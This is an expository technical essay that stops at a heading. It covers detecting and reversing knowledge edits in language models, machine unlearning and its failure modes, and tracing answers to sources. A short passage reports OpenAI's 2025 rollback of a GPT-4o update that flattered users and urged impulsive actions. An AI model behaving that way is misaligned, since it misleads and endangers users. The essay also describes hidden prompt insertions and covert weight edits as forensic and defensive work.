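Saving every checkpoint in full wastes storage when most edits change a small part of the model. *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023) describes an extension that lets Git, the version-tracking system, handle model weights more efficiently. Other tools at the time treated a checkpoint as one large file, so changing a single weight meant storing the whole file again.

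Git-Theta divides a checkpoint into its matrices and vectors. When the operator saves a new version, Git-Theta stores only those that have changed. If the change has a simple form, such as a few altered entries or a product of small matrices, it stores the change instead of the new values. To load a version, it goes back through the history until it finds complete values and then reapplies the changes in order.

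How much storage Git-Theta saves depends on the kind of update. On a model with 3 billion weights, a LoRA update took 0.27 gigabytes with Git-Theta, compared with 11.4 gigabytes for a full copy. Fine-tuning that changed every weight still took 10.6 gigabytes. Git-Theta was slower, taking almost eight minutes to add the LoRA version, compared with under two and a half for the ordinary method.

Comparing two versions of the weights also narrows a reviewer's search, because the comparison lists which matrices changed. An ordinary file-comparison tool can report only that the two files differ. The list could confirm that the Osei edit changed one matrix in one layer, as recorded, but not that the edit was about Osei.

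Because of rounding, rebuilding weights from the same chain of changes can give slightly different results on different machines or with different software libraries, and an ordinary hash would mark those differences as changes. Git-Theta avoids these false alarms with a tolerant hash, which is very likely to match when two sets of values are less than $10^{-8}$ apart. Weights that are slightly further apart get a closer check. However, a match no longer proves that the weights are identical bit for bit, and Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that a match doesn't guarantee identical behaviour either. An operator who has to prove exact restoration should also keep an ordinary hash of the full checkpoint.

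Git-Theta can return the matrix to its state before the Osei edit while keeping the later versions in the history. But removing one change from the middle of the history still works only if the later changes don't overlap with it.

### An update that stays in its own file

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, never alter the released file, so they don't need to subtract anything from altered weights to undo an edit. Their method relies on how developers compress models. A 4-bit release stores each weight as one of 16 codes, and each block of weights shares a scale. Rounding to a code discards the weight's exact value, so each code corresponds to an interval of values, which they call a cell.

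The method trains a small shift for each weight that keeps it inside its cell:

$$W = \hat{W} + M \odot \tanh(s\,BA^{\top})$$

Here $\hat{W}$ contains the values in the released file, and $M$ gives each weight's distance to the nearer edge of its cell. $A$ and $B$ are the two small matrices that training adjusts, $s$ is a fixed number, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The function $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, so no weight can reach the edge of its cell, however long training runs. Rounding the updated weights again with the original scales gives back the released codes.

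The operator ships $A$ and $B$ as a separate file, which takes 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes for models with 27 to 31 billion weights. Deleting that file restores the released model exactly. The same is true of an ordinary LoRA file if the operator keeps it separate from the weights. In-cell training also guarantees that if someone merges the update into the weights, rounding them again recovers the released version.

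The guarantee depends on the numerical precision in which the weights are stored. In one run on an 8-billion-weight model, the researchers merged an update and stored the result in fp16, and rounding moved 37,443 of 6.9 billion weights out of their cells. With a 32-bit format, no weights left their cells. The researchers fixed the problem by excluding from training the few weights whose cells were too narrow for fp16.

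The method wrote 83% to 99% of a set of real facts into published 4-bit releases of Qwen3 and Gemma models, but the models lost some general ability in the process. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text, accuracy fell by 6 to 7 percentage points for models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights, by 2.5 points at 27 billion and by 4.1 at 32 billion. Scores on the harder set of ARC, a test of school science questions, rose at every size, and the researchers can't explain why. Each of these results comes from a single run. In a longer experiment, the researchers wrote six sets of facts in turn into an 8-billion-weight model, and its HellaSwag accuracy fell from 67.7% to 54.0%.

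Liu and colleagues state that tests of the released model do not carry over to the updated one. The updated model calculates with different weights, even though the underlying file hasn't changed, so an auditor has to test its behaviour again. The check on the codes doesn't cover the update's content, so an update full of false facts would pass as easily as the Osei correction. The operator still has a fixed, tested version to return to.

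Removing one correction among many is harder. The researchers tried giving several independent updates a share of each cell, so that an operator could add them together and remove any one exactly. Two updates on different subjects kept 87% of their facts when combined, four kept 51%, and eight kept 2%. Forty-one separate corrections are well beyond that range. The Velmora operator would have to train all of them into one file and, once the filing arrived, discard that file and train a new one on the forty that were right.

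## Undoing a weight edit when no record exists

Suppose another company buys the Velmora assistant and receives only its latest checkpoint. The seller made the Osei correction and the forty others as weight edits, kept no earlier copy of the weights and has lost its list of changes. If the model began as a public release, the buyer can download that release and compare the two sets of weights. Otherwise, the buyer has no delta to subtract and no old answers to check against, so it cannot restore the earlier weights exactly. It can still try to reverse an edit's effect on the model's behaviour, because methods such as ROME leave a pattern in the weights that software can look for.

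### How an edit stands out in a matrix

Singular value decomposition rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple components. Each component is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, scaled by a strength called its singular value:

$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \cdots$$

Every column $u_i$ and row $v_i^{\top}$ has length 1, so the singular value $\sigma_i$ alone gives the component's strength. The sum runs from the strongest component to the weakest. Every matrix has such a decomposition, and standard software computes it.

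ROME's change to a matrix is also a column multiplied by a row. It has to be strong enough to make "Daniel Osei" win over whatever the rest of the model favours, so it tends to end up among the largest components of the edited matrix. In a small example, an edit adds 10 to one entry:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&11\end{pmatrix}$$

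The edited matrix has components of strength 11 and 2. Someone who has never seen the original can drop the stronger component, which leaves 2 and 0 on the diagonal. This removes the edit, but also the 1 that was in the original matrix.

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* compares the direction of known ROME updates with the components of the edited matrices. On GPT-2 XL, the largest component had a similarity to the update of 0.98 out of 1. On GPT-J, its similarity was 0.77, and the second component also resembled the update. On Llama 3 8B, no component averaged above 0.37, and the resemblance was spread over several of the largest.

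### Finding out what somebody edited

The buyer first has to find the edited layer. This is easy in the GPT models because ROME pushes most rows of the edited matrix in the same direction, making them more alike. On GPT-2 XL, the average similarity between rows rose to at least 60 times its normal value. This increase in similarity does not appear in Llama 3, where the update pushes about half the rows in one direction and half in the opposite direction.

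A different test found some difference between edited and unedited matrices in Llama 3. The researchers dropped between 0 and 15 of the largest components, had the model continue 100 Wikipedia passages each time, and counted the distinct continuations. Edited matrices gave an average of 1.84 per passage, and unedited ones gave 1.36. The buyer can't tell from these averages how often the test would be wrong about a particular model.

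To recover the new answer that an edit inserted, the same researchers built a tool called EditScope. They made 600 copies of a matrix, each with one known edit, and put them into the model in turn. The input was always the same five meaningless tokens, so only the matrix varied. They then trained the other weights in that layer until the model output the new answer from each edit. On edits not used in training, the tool gave the correct answer in 88.5% to 99.7% of cases, depending on the model and the version of ROME. For types of fact absent from the training set, the range was 85% to 99.7%.

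EditScope would give the buyer Osei's name, but not the company or the job. A separate classifier used the weights to predict which of 30 types of fact had been edited. It was right 65% of the time on GPT-2 XL and 27% on Llama 3, compared with under 4% for guessing.

The 600 training copies started from the unedited matrix, which the buyer doesn't have. The buyer would have to make its practice edits on top of the seller's, which is harder than the task in the experiments, and the Velmora matrix contains 41 edits instead of one. EditScope also named the right answer only 2% to 3% of the time when the edits were made with AlphaEdit, which steers its changes away from directions that the model uses for other knowledge. The researchers think AlphaEdit makes the new answer less dominant in the weights.

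### Dropping the largest components

Reversing an edit doesn't require knowing what it changed. The researchers took 310 models with one ROME edit each, dropped the largest components from the edited matrix, and compared each model's next word with the unedited model's. The table shows the number of components that worked best for each model. All but the second column are percentages of edits.

| Model | Components dropped | Original word restored | Edited word remains | Some other word | Original word restored when dropping only one component |
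|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 87.1 |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0 | 2.3 | 17.7 | 32.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0 | 6.5 | 13.5 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9 | 26.1 | 11.0 | 31.9 |

The researchers found the best number of components to drop by checking against the original model, which the buyer can't do. This hardly matters for ROME, since dropping 15 components from every model comes within 1.5 points of the best result, but other methods are much more sensitive to the number. With MEND, which computes its edits using a separately trained network, dropping one component from the edited GPT-J restored 71% of the original words, while dropping two restored 11%. Reversing AlphaEdit's edits on Llama 3 required dropping 2,162 components and restored only 64% of the original words. A buyer who doesn't know which method the seller used therefore doesn't know how many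 components to drop.

Dropping components to reverse the edit did not noticeably harm Llama 3's general ability. It scored about as well on six language tests as the edited model had, but it was not compared with the original model.

### Why the old answer is harder to recover

For all four models, the edited word disappeared more often than the original one returned. Recovery is the stricter test because the model must give the original word, rather than any word other than the edited one.

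The dropped components also contain more than the edit. Jiang and colleagues point out that a single component may carry information about several facts, so removing it can take away some of what the model needs to give its old answer, like the missing 1 in the small example. One of the Llama 3 edits made the model say that the singer Doug Paisley was a citizen of Belgium. The model had answered Canada before the edit, but after the reversal it answered the United States.

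The same could happen with Velmora. A buyer who checks only that the assistant no longer names Osei might not notice that it now names someone other than Marsh.

### Reversing some edits and keeping the rest

Dropping whole components would also remove many of the forty good corrections. The selective method that Jiang and colleagues propose tries to avoid this by working inside the components. It takes the largest 256 or 512, depending on the model, and attaches a gate to every number in their columns and rows. A gate is a multiplier between 0 and 1. With gates $g_i$ and $h_i$, a component becomes

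$$\sigma_i\,(g_i \odot u_i)(h_i \odot v_i)^{\top}$$

The method then stretches each column and row back to its original length.

All gates start at 0.9, and training adjusts them using reworded questions about the facts to reverse. Since the original model is missing, the training target is the edited model with all of those large components dropped. A penalty discourages changes at any point in the question except the last token of the subject's name, where methods like ROME make their edits. Much of the protection for other facts comes from this penalty. Without it, the share of other edits that survived on GPT-2 XL fell from 74% to 23%.

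The buyer needs to know which facts to reverse, but it doesn't need a list of the edits it wants to keep. Jiang and colleagues assumed that an earlier detection step had identified the facts to reverse, and did not test what happens when that step makes mistakes.

They compared the gates with editing the model again, using AlphaEdit to push the selected facts towards the same stand-in. Each model had 100 ROME edits, of which they reversed 50. For edits to keep, the figures are the percentage of facts on which the next word matched the edited model. For edits to reverse, they are the percentage on which it matched the original model. CounterFact is the dataset of false replacements from the rollback tests, and ZsRE is a set of factual questions.

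| Dataset and model | Kept, editing again | Kept, gates | Reversed, editing again | Reversed, gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, GPT-2 XL | 85 | 74 | 85 | 96 |
| CounterFact, Mistral 7B | 94 | 90 | 81 | 84 |
| CounterFact, Llama 3 8B | 91 | 84 | 76 | 76 |
| ZsRE, GPT-2 XL | 47 | 77 | 99 | 97 |
| ZsRE, Mistral 7B | 77 | 93 | 97 | 95 |
| ZsRE, Llama 3 8B | 86 | 87 | 61 | 73 |

On CounterFact, re-editing the model preserved more of the other edits than the gates did, but the gates reversed at least as many of the edits chosen for removal. On ZsRE, the gates usually preserved more. Jiang and colleagues suggest that repeated editing does more damage on ZsRE because the same subjects recur. Each figure averages only two runs, and some runs differed widely, so the small gaps in the table mean little.

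The Velmora buyer has one wrong fact to reverse, and editing again looks like the better choice for that. When Jiang and colleagues reversed CounterFact edits one at a time on GPT-J, editing again preserved 99% of the other edits and restored the original word in 77% of cases. The gates preserved 93% of the other edits and restored the original word in 81% of cases.

The wording of the test question also affects the result. The gates learn from rewordings of the prompts used to make the edits. On the exact prompts, they restored the original word in only 46% to 80% of cases across the same six combinations. If an investor happened to phrase the question as the seller had, the model could still answer that Osei is chief executive.

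### One mask for many edits

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for a single correction that would undo many different edits. Their mask sets the weights at chosen positions in an edited matrix to zero. They trained a separate mask for each combination of model and editing method. For ROME, they trained the mask on 3,000 edits, each made to its own copy of the matrix, and tested it on 1,700 others about the same ten types of fact. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits to the model together, trained the mask on one of the altered layers, and tested it on 1,000 different edits.

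On unseen edits, the masked models ranked the original answer above the edited one in 68% to 82% of cases, compared with at most 7% before masking. By a stricter measure, their most likely next word matched the original model's in 60% to 78% of cases. The masks removed 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in the layer.

Masking repaired some of the wider damage that ROME had done to GPT-2 XL. Editing had raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. ROME had barely damaged Llama 3.2, and the mask made its perplexity slightly worse.

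The buyer couldn't train such a mask, because training requires the original model and the original answers. A developer that still has both could train one and publish it for people who hold edited copies of its model. The mask would work only for that model and that layer.

### Whether an edit erases the old fact

Holmov and colleagues argue that ROME and MEMIT suppress old knowledge without overwriting it. They traced how much each layer contributes to the model's answer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution was about 35 times its usual size. The attention layers after it, which carry information from one word to another, contributed far more to the edited answer than they had to the original one. The other later layers behaved much as before. The mask removed the attention layers' extra contribution, and the old answers came back.

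The results on unseen edits are good evidence that the old facts survived editing. The mask's training did not include those facts, so the old answers must have come from weights that the edit left usable. This is plausible because ROME changes only one of the model's many matrices, and does so by adding to the existing weights.

The claim that edits depend on this mechanism is weaker. When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place during editing, the success rate of new edits fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that the mechanism is necessary, but more than a third of the edits succeeded without the masked weights. Some of the other edits may have failed simply because ROME was applied to a damaged matrix.

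If the old fact is still in the model, it can return without anyone trying to restore it. Xie and colleagues (2025), discussed by Holmov and colleagues, found that adversarial prompts make edited models go back to their original knowledge. They traced this partly to particular attention components in later layers. Ren and colleagues saw edited reasoning models return to outdated facts in their intermediate steps without such prompts.

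An experiment by Jiang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On CounterFact, models with ROME edits almost never began an answer with the original model's first word. When the researchers supplied that word, the edited models matched 39% to 55% of the words that followed in the original model's answer. This figure overstates how much of the old fact survived, because some of the matches come from ordinary grammar. Two models that start a sentence the same way will often continue it the same way.

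Resurfacing also affects the corrections the buyer wants to keep. With one of the other forty corrections in place, the assistant may answer every direct question about a company's new chief executive correctly but still name the predecessor when an investor starts the sentence differently.

### Edits made only in the prompt

Someone can also change an answer by inserting text before the user's question, without altering any weights. An operator who can see the prompt can undo this by deleting the text. If the service hides the full prompt, users can't tell whether anything was added.

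Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make LLMs Forget*, trained artificial tokens to cancel the effect of text inserted before a question in the prompt. These tokens are vectors that correspond to no real word, and they are placed between the inserted text and the question. Training adjusts only these vectors, not the model's weights, until the model responds as if it had received the question alone. The inserted text always asserted a false fact, and it lengthened the prompt from 8 tokens to about 877 on average.

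With the inserted text in place, the models gave their original next word at most about 2% of the time. Adding one artificial token raised this to an average of 79% on GPT-J and 82% on Llama 3.1 8B, and ten tokens raised it to 83% and 84%. Results on the smaller GPT-2 XL varied widely between training runs.

Tokens from the model's existing vocabulary would be more convenient, because anyone could type them. On Llama 3.1, none of those the researchers found restored even 1% of the answers. On the two GPT models, the marker for the start of a new text restored 76% and 61%, presumably because the models had learned in training that the text before it is unrelated to the text after it.

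The artificial tokens also changed about 9% to 15% of answers when nobody had inserted anything, so Youssef and colleagues suggest using them only when someone suspects an edit. Their detector uses the probabilities of the ten most likely next words. When it flagged an answer as edited, it was right 80% to 88% of the time.

Adding the tokens requires access to the model's internals, which an ordinary user doesn't have, and a company with that access can often read the prompt anyway. A token that makes a model disregard earlier text might also make it disregard a correct passage from a retrieval store. When asked about Velmora, the model could ignore the filing that names Ruth Calder and go back to answering Helen Marsh.

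### More edits, larger models and fine-tuning

All of these experiments used open models with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights, much smaller than today's leading systems. Within that range, prompt edits were easier to reverse in larger models and ROME edits were harder, so the results give little basis for predicting what would happen at a larger scale.

The number of edits also affects how well the gates work. After 1,000 edits, they still worked fairly well with some combinations of editing method and model. With AlphaEdit on GPT-2 XL, they reversed 80% of the chosen CounterFact edits and preserved 76% of the rest, but with MEMIT on Llama 3, they reversed 30% and preserved 28%. Editing the model again reversed none of those edits. Jiang and colleagues think that edits overlap more within the same components as they accumulate, and that spreading them over several layers, as MEMIT does,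 makes them harder to separate.

The researchers also knew which editing method had produced each model. Most of their test edits replaced a well-known fact with an arbitrary false one, such as placing a Spanish university in Sweden. An ordinary correction like Osei's appointment may leave a fainter pattern, particularly if the model had only weakly encoded who ran Velmora before the edit.

None of the four papers reports an attempt to reverse ordinary fine-tuning, and their results don't suggest that its many small adjustments are concentrated in a few large components. If the buyer can't tell whether the seller edited Osei's name into one matrix or trained the model on the newspaper report, it doesn't know whether dropping any component would help.

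## Undoing what training taught

If the seller of the Velmora assistant had trained Daniel Osei's name into the model, the buyer would probably find no single strong component to remove. A seller who had kept the checkpoint from before the training run could more easily put it back into service, which would remove everything the run taught. Removing only what one document taught is much harder. Most exact methods need preparation before training starts, and the methods that don't often leave the knowledge recoverable.

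### Returning to the previous version

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

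The company had missed the problem in its review before the release. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the favourable results. It later called this the wrong decision and added a sycophancy test.

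The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem, partly because a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Engineers didn't need this diagnosis to roll back the update, only the old version of the model. The rollback removed every change in the update, including whatever the model had learned from the fresher data.

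If the company served the same files as before, it restored the weights exactly, though outsiders couldn't check this. The Velmora operator could do the same, but would lose any corrections trained in since.

### Retraining only the part that saw the document

The obvious way to remove one document and keep the rest is to train again without it. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is expensive and may be impossible, because privacy rules can prevent a company from keeping the original data indefinitely. Subtracting the document's effect is no easier, because each training step starts from weights that all the earlier documents helped to shape. A document near the start of a run therefore influences every step that follows.

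Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed limiting that influence in advance. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), divides the data into shards, with each document in only one, and trains a separate model on each shard. The trainer also divides each shard into slices and adds them to the training one at a time, saving the weights after each. All the models answer each question, and the system returns the majority answer.

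To remove a document, the trainer finds the shard that contains it, loads the weights that shard's model had before training on the document's slice, and retrains from there without the document. The other models were never trained on the document, so they don't need to change. The resulting models have the same probability distribution as if the document had never been in the training data.

In the best case, removing one document from a system with $S$ shards and $R$ slices per shard is $S(R+1)/2$ times faster than full retraining. With 20 shards of 50 slices, that is 510 times. The measured gains were far smaller because they covered several requests and less favourable positions. Using the same numbers of shards and slices, Bourtoule and colleagues processed eight requests 4.63 times faster on shopping records and 18 requests 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy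 fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, 39 requests took 1.36 times less work, but accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model had learned from only a twentieth of the data. Starting from a model already trained on other images greatly reduced that drop in accuracy.

Storage is another problem. Twenty shards of 50 slices produce 1,000 saved states. For a model with 70 billion weights, each state would take up 140 gigabytes, for a total of 140 terabytes, and every question would have to pass through 20 such models.

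The time savings also shrink as deletions spread across the shards. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops helping once there are about three times as many requests as shards. Warnecke and colleagues calculated that changes to 150 randomly placed documents are enough to affect all 20 shards. Even if only 60 articles repeated the Osei story, about 19 of the 20 shards would, on average, contain at least one of them.

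The operator could put everything about Velmora in one shard, but then only one of the 20 models would be trained on the news about the company. The other 19 would probably still name Helen Marsh and outvote that model. Majority voting works better for patterns that appear throughout the data than for a fact from a single report.

### Replaying the training run

Abdullah X uses one model and records its training in enough detail to repeat it. Before training begins, his system fixes the order of the examples and divides them into small groups called microbatches. The optimiser may add up the gradients from several microbatches before it changes the weights. For each microbatch, the system writes a 32-byte log record.

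| Field | Bytes | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Tag for the ordered examples | 8 | Checks that the replay uses the right examples in the right order |
| Random seed | 8 | Repeats the random choices made in training |
| Learning rate | 4 | Repeats the size of the weight change |
| Optimiser step | 4 | Identifies the weight change the microbatch belongs to |
| Microbatch length | 2 | Checks the number of examples |
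| Flags | 2 | Mark the last microbatch before a weight change |
| Checksum | 4 | Detects a corrupted record |

A separate file lists the examples' full identifiers. In the largest experiment, the log and this file took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint with its optimiser state.

When someone asks for examples to be removed, the system finds the first optimiser step that used any of them. It then loads the latest checkpoint saved before that step, which none of the unwanted examples could have influenced. It builds a new data store without them and repeats the recorded run from the checkpoint. The system replaces each unwanted example with a dummy text that has a weight of zero, so it adds nothing to the gradient.

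Two further rules keep the replay exact. The system adds up the examples' errors instead of averaging them, because removing one example from an average would change how much each of the others counts. It also skips any optimiser step that contains only dummies, because the optimiser could otherwise still change the model's weights using earlier gradients.

Abdullah X tested this on Pythia 2.8B by continuing its training on 20,256 examples and then removing 1,013 of them, chosen at random. He compared the result with a separate reference run of the same reduced training, in which the unwanted examples were still in storage but had zero weight. All 2,775,208,960 numbers in the model's state matched bit for bit, and so did the optimiser's state. This is good evidence that the replay reached its declared target without needing the deleted text. However, the two runs shared most of their code,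 so the comparison wouldn't reveal an error in that code.

The result is strict counterfactual removal, matching one particular version of the training run without the unwanted examples. The replay took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original run's 3,183, because one of the unwanted examples appeared in the second of 1,266 optimiser steps and the replay had to start from the beginning.

Some arithmetic shows that this was no accident. If $n$ unwanted examples fall at random points in a run, they divide it into $n+1$ stretches with the same average length. Only the first stretch is free of their influence, so the earliest example is expected at $1/(n+1)$ of the way through. Even with a checkpoint saved at exactly the right moment, the system has to replay an average share of

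$$1-\frac{1}{n+1}=\frac{n}{n+1}$$

Removing one example requires replaying half the training run on average, removing nine requires replaying 90%, and removing 203 requires replaying about 99.5%. Repeated passes over the data increase these fractions. If the trainer goes through the data five times in a new random order each time, a document first appears, on average, halfway through the first pass. That is a tenth of the way through the run, so removing the document means replaying about 90% of the training.

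Deleting examples takes less computation when they all come late in training. On a smaller Pythia model, removing a group of examples from late in the run required replaying only 41% of the steps. If the Velmora operator trained in the 41 corrections in date order, the Osei correction came first, so removing it means repeating almost the whole run. If it had come last, the operator could have kept nearly all the training before it.

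The method also has to be in place from the start of the run, because nobody can reconstruct its records later. Abdullah X showed exact replay only on a single graphics processor with fixed software and settings, and for one deletion request per run. He didn't test it on many processors at once, which is how large developers train. His experiments continued training existing models, so they don't show that anyone could replay the original training of a leading model.

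An exact match also doesn't guarantee different answers. In another experiment, Abdullah X removed 400 of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about invented authors from a training run on Llama 3.2 1B. The new model scored almost the same as the original on the removed questions. He draws no conclusion about forgetting, because he hadn't measured how much the original run taught the model about those authors.

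### Approximate unlearning and its failures

Most unlearning methods for language models start from the finished model and need no record of how it was trained. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step to make the unwanted text less likely. This can soon damage the rest of the model, so developers usually take small steps while also training on documents they want the model to retain. The model may stop giving the unwanted answers, but this is at best a behavioural reversal, and it is often fragile.

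*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily the old behaviour returns. In Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, one version of gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the unwanted material from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the step size. One further pass of training on that material brought accuracy back to about 77%. Some of this recovery may be the model learning the material afresh, but training on the retained data or on unrelated text also brought performance back, though more slowly.

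*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the old knowledge survives. The researchers made a model unlearn ten of the 200 invented authors in TOFU, the dataset Abdullah X also used. They then trained it further on one of two sets of questions. The first asked about the unlearned authors' birthplaces and other details, and often included their names. The second asked for other authors' full names, in the same form as the questions the model had unlearned.

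Training on the second set restored more of the missing names, even though it didn't contain them. In one test, a few training steps on it restored some names, while many steps on the first set restored none. Yoon and colleagues conclude that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic. If the Velmora operator unlearned the Osei report and then trained the model on next month's appointments, sentences of the form "X is the chief executive of Y" could restore what it had unlearned. Rewording the unwanted material in many ways before unlearning it reduced the effect.

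Compressing a model's weights to 4 bits each can also undo unlearning, without further training. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning methods that also protect the model's other knowledge. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after compression to 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from about 13% to 54% on a set of BBC news articles.

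The main explanation is that unlearning changes most weights very little. If it moves a weight from 0.412 to 0.409 and the compressed format stores weights in steps of 0.1, both values round to 0.4 and the change disappears. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested six methods on Llama 3.1 8B and found that typical changes were 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest rounding step. Most of the methods that survived compression had hardly changed the model's answers before it. But how much knowledge returns depends on the test. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, accuracy recovered by only a few percentage points.

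Newer methods do better. Sadhu and colleagues choose the layers that seem most responsible for the unwanted answers and enlarge any change there that rounding would otherwise erase. With their method, accuracy on the unwanted questions fell by another four points after compression. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its unlearning largely survived 8-bit and 4-bit rounding, though the 4-bit models lost some general ability. Wang and colleagues' method reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In one comparison of 4-bit models, it lowered the score on unwanted knowledge from 50.9 to 33.0, but also lowered the score on knowledge to be kept from 45.8 to 38.9.

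Further training doesn't always restore unlearned knowledge either. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) presents JensUn, a method that kept accuracy on the questions the model was meant to unlearn at 3% after fine-tuning on either unrelated or related text. In a harder test, the researchers retrained the model on those questions from two of five topics. Accuracy on the other three topics rose to 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000.

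These results show that approximate unlearning does not always fail. But each method's developers chose the tests it passed, and a different kind of training or compression might still bring the knowledge back. An operator who relies on one of these methods should test the compressed model that investors will use, and repeat the tests after every later training run.

Providing evidence of removal is also a problem. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh A.P., 2026) scored eleven unlearning methods on four requirements. The model should lose the unwanted knowledge and keep the rest, outsiders shouldn't be able to tell what was removed, and the provider should be able to show that unlearning affected the data it was asked to remove differently from other data. No method met all four.

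For the last requirement, the provider compares the probabilities that the original and unlearned models give to the same answer. For an answer of $n$ tokens, the score is

$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t)-\log p_{\text{unlearned}}(y_t)\right)$$

where $p(y_t)$ is the probability of token $y_t$ given the question and the earlier tokens. A high score means that the unlearned model finds the answer much less likely. If the requested data has high scores and the retained data has low ones, the provider can show that unlearning had a targeted effect on behaviour. It can't show that the data's influence has gone, and Thudi and colleagues' forging argument would apply to any attempt to prove that from the weights.

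The remedy from Tiwary and colleagues makes the difference especially clear because it keeps the original model in service. The model drafts each answer, and a filter rejects any draft with a high score. The model then writes another draft without the words that led to the rejection. In the Velmora assistant, this could stop Osei's name from reaching investors, but the model would still contain it.

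### Training modules that can be taken out

A developer can also separate sources in advance without training a full set of voting models. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) does this with a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of several parallel networks, called experts. It starts with a model of 7 billion weights trained on public text. Each data owner copies part of every layer and trains the copy on its own data while the public model stays frozen. The owner also trains a router embedding, a vector that helps the router send suitable text to the new expert. The developer can then combine the experts into one model without joint training.

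To withdraw an owner's whole data collection, the operator deletes that owner's expert and router embedding. None of the other owners trained on the data, so the remaining model is the one that would have existed if the owner had never taken part. This counterfactual removal requires no retraining.

The guarantee weakens if the operator uses an optional final step that tunes the router. This step adjusts all the router embeddings together while every expert is present, so the embeddings that remain after a deletion may still reflect the deleted expert. To remove that influence, the operator would have to restore the untuned embeddings or repeat the tuning without that expert. Skipping the tuning lowered the average score in the main test only slightly, from 52.4 to 51.3.

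Removal also doesn't affect copies of the same material elsewhere. Shi and colleagues simulated seven private collections, including news, code and mathematics, and designed them not to overlap with one another or with the public text. Real collections are less cleanly separated, and a reprint of the Osei report in another owner's data would survive the deletion.

Removing an expert also does not take away everything the model can do with a subject. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and hardly changed on other tasks. But the researchers had filtered news articles out of the public model's training text, and that model alone still scored 76.0 on news writing, against 80.7 for the full model.

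They also tested whether models would reproduce private documents, by supplying the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematics documents and sampling ten continuations of each. The mathematics expert closely reproduced 1.6% of the documents, and a combined model containing it reproduced 0.7%. The public model, which had seen none of the collection, reproduced 0.1%, apparently because some openings have a predictable continuation. An auditor who gets a deleted document out of a model therefore can't assume that the deletion failed.

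Keeping the data separate lowers quality somewhat. In a smaller test with four collections, the modular model averaged 47.8, while an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together averaged 51.5 with about twice as much computing power. With equal computing power and half the data, the ordinary mixture averaged 46.3. The full modular model also takes more computing power to run, with 20 billion weights active for each token compared with the public model's 7 billion.

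The main drawback for the Velmora operator is that only whole modules can be removed cleanly. If a newspaper had trained an expert on its archive, deleting that expert would remove the Osei report along with every other article the newspaper had published. To remove only the report, the newspaper would have to retrain the expert, on 50 billion tokens in the researchers' set-up, or replay a training run it had logged from the start.

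## Tracing an answer to its source

Deleting a document or a trained module corrects the Velmora assistant only if Daniel Osei's name came from that document or module. To find out beforehand, the operator has to trace the answer. The obvious place to start is the citation the assistant gives.

Suppose the assistant writes "Daniel Osei is the chief executive of Velmora Freight [1]", and the marker links to D-8841, the newspaper report. An investor might take the marker to mean that the report exists, that it supports the sentence, or that it caused the model to write the sentence. The investor can check the first by opening the link and the second by reading the report. The third is harder to establish because the cause lies in the model's calculation. The sentence can be false even if all three are true. Osei never got the job, although the report exists, supports the sentence and may well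 have caused the model to write it.

### How a model can cite a passage it did not use

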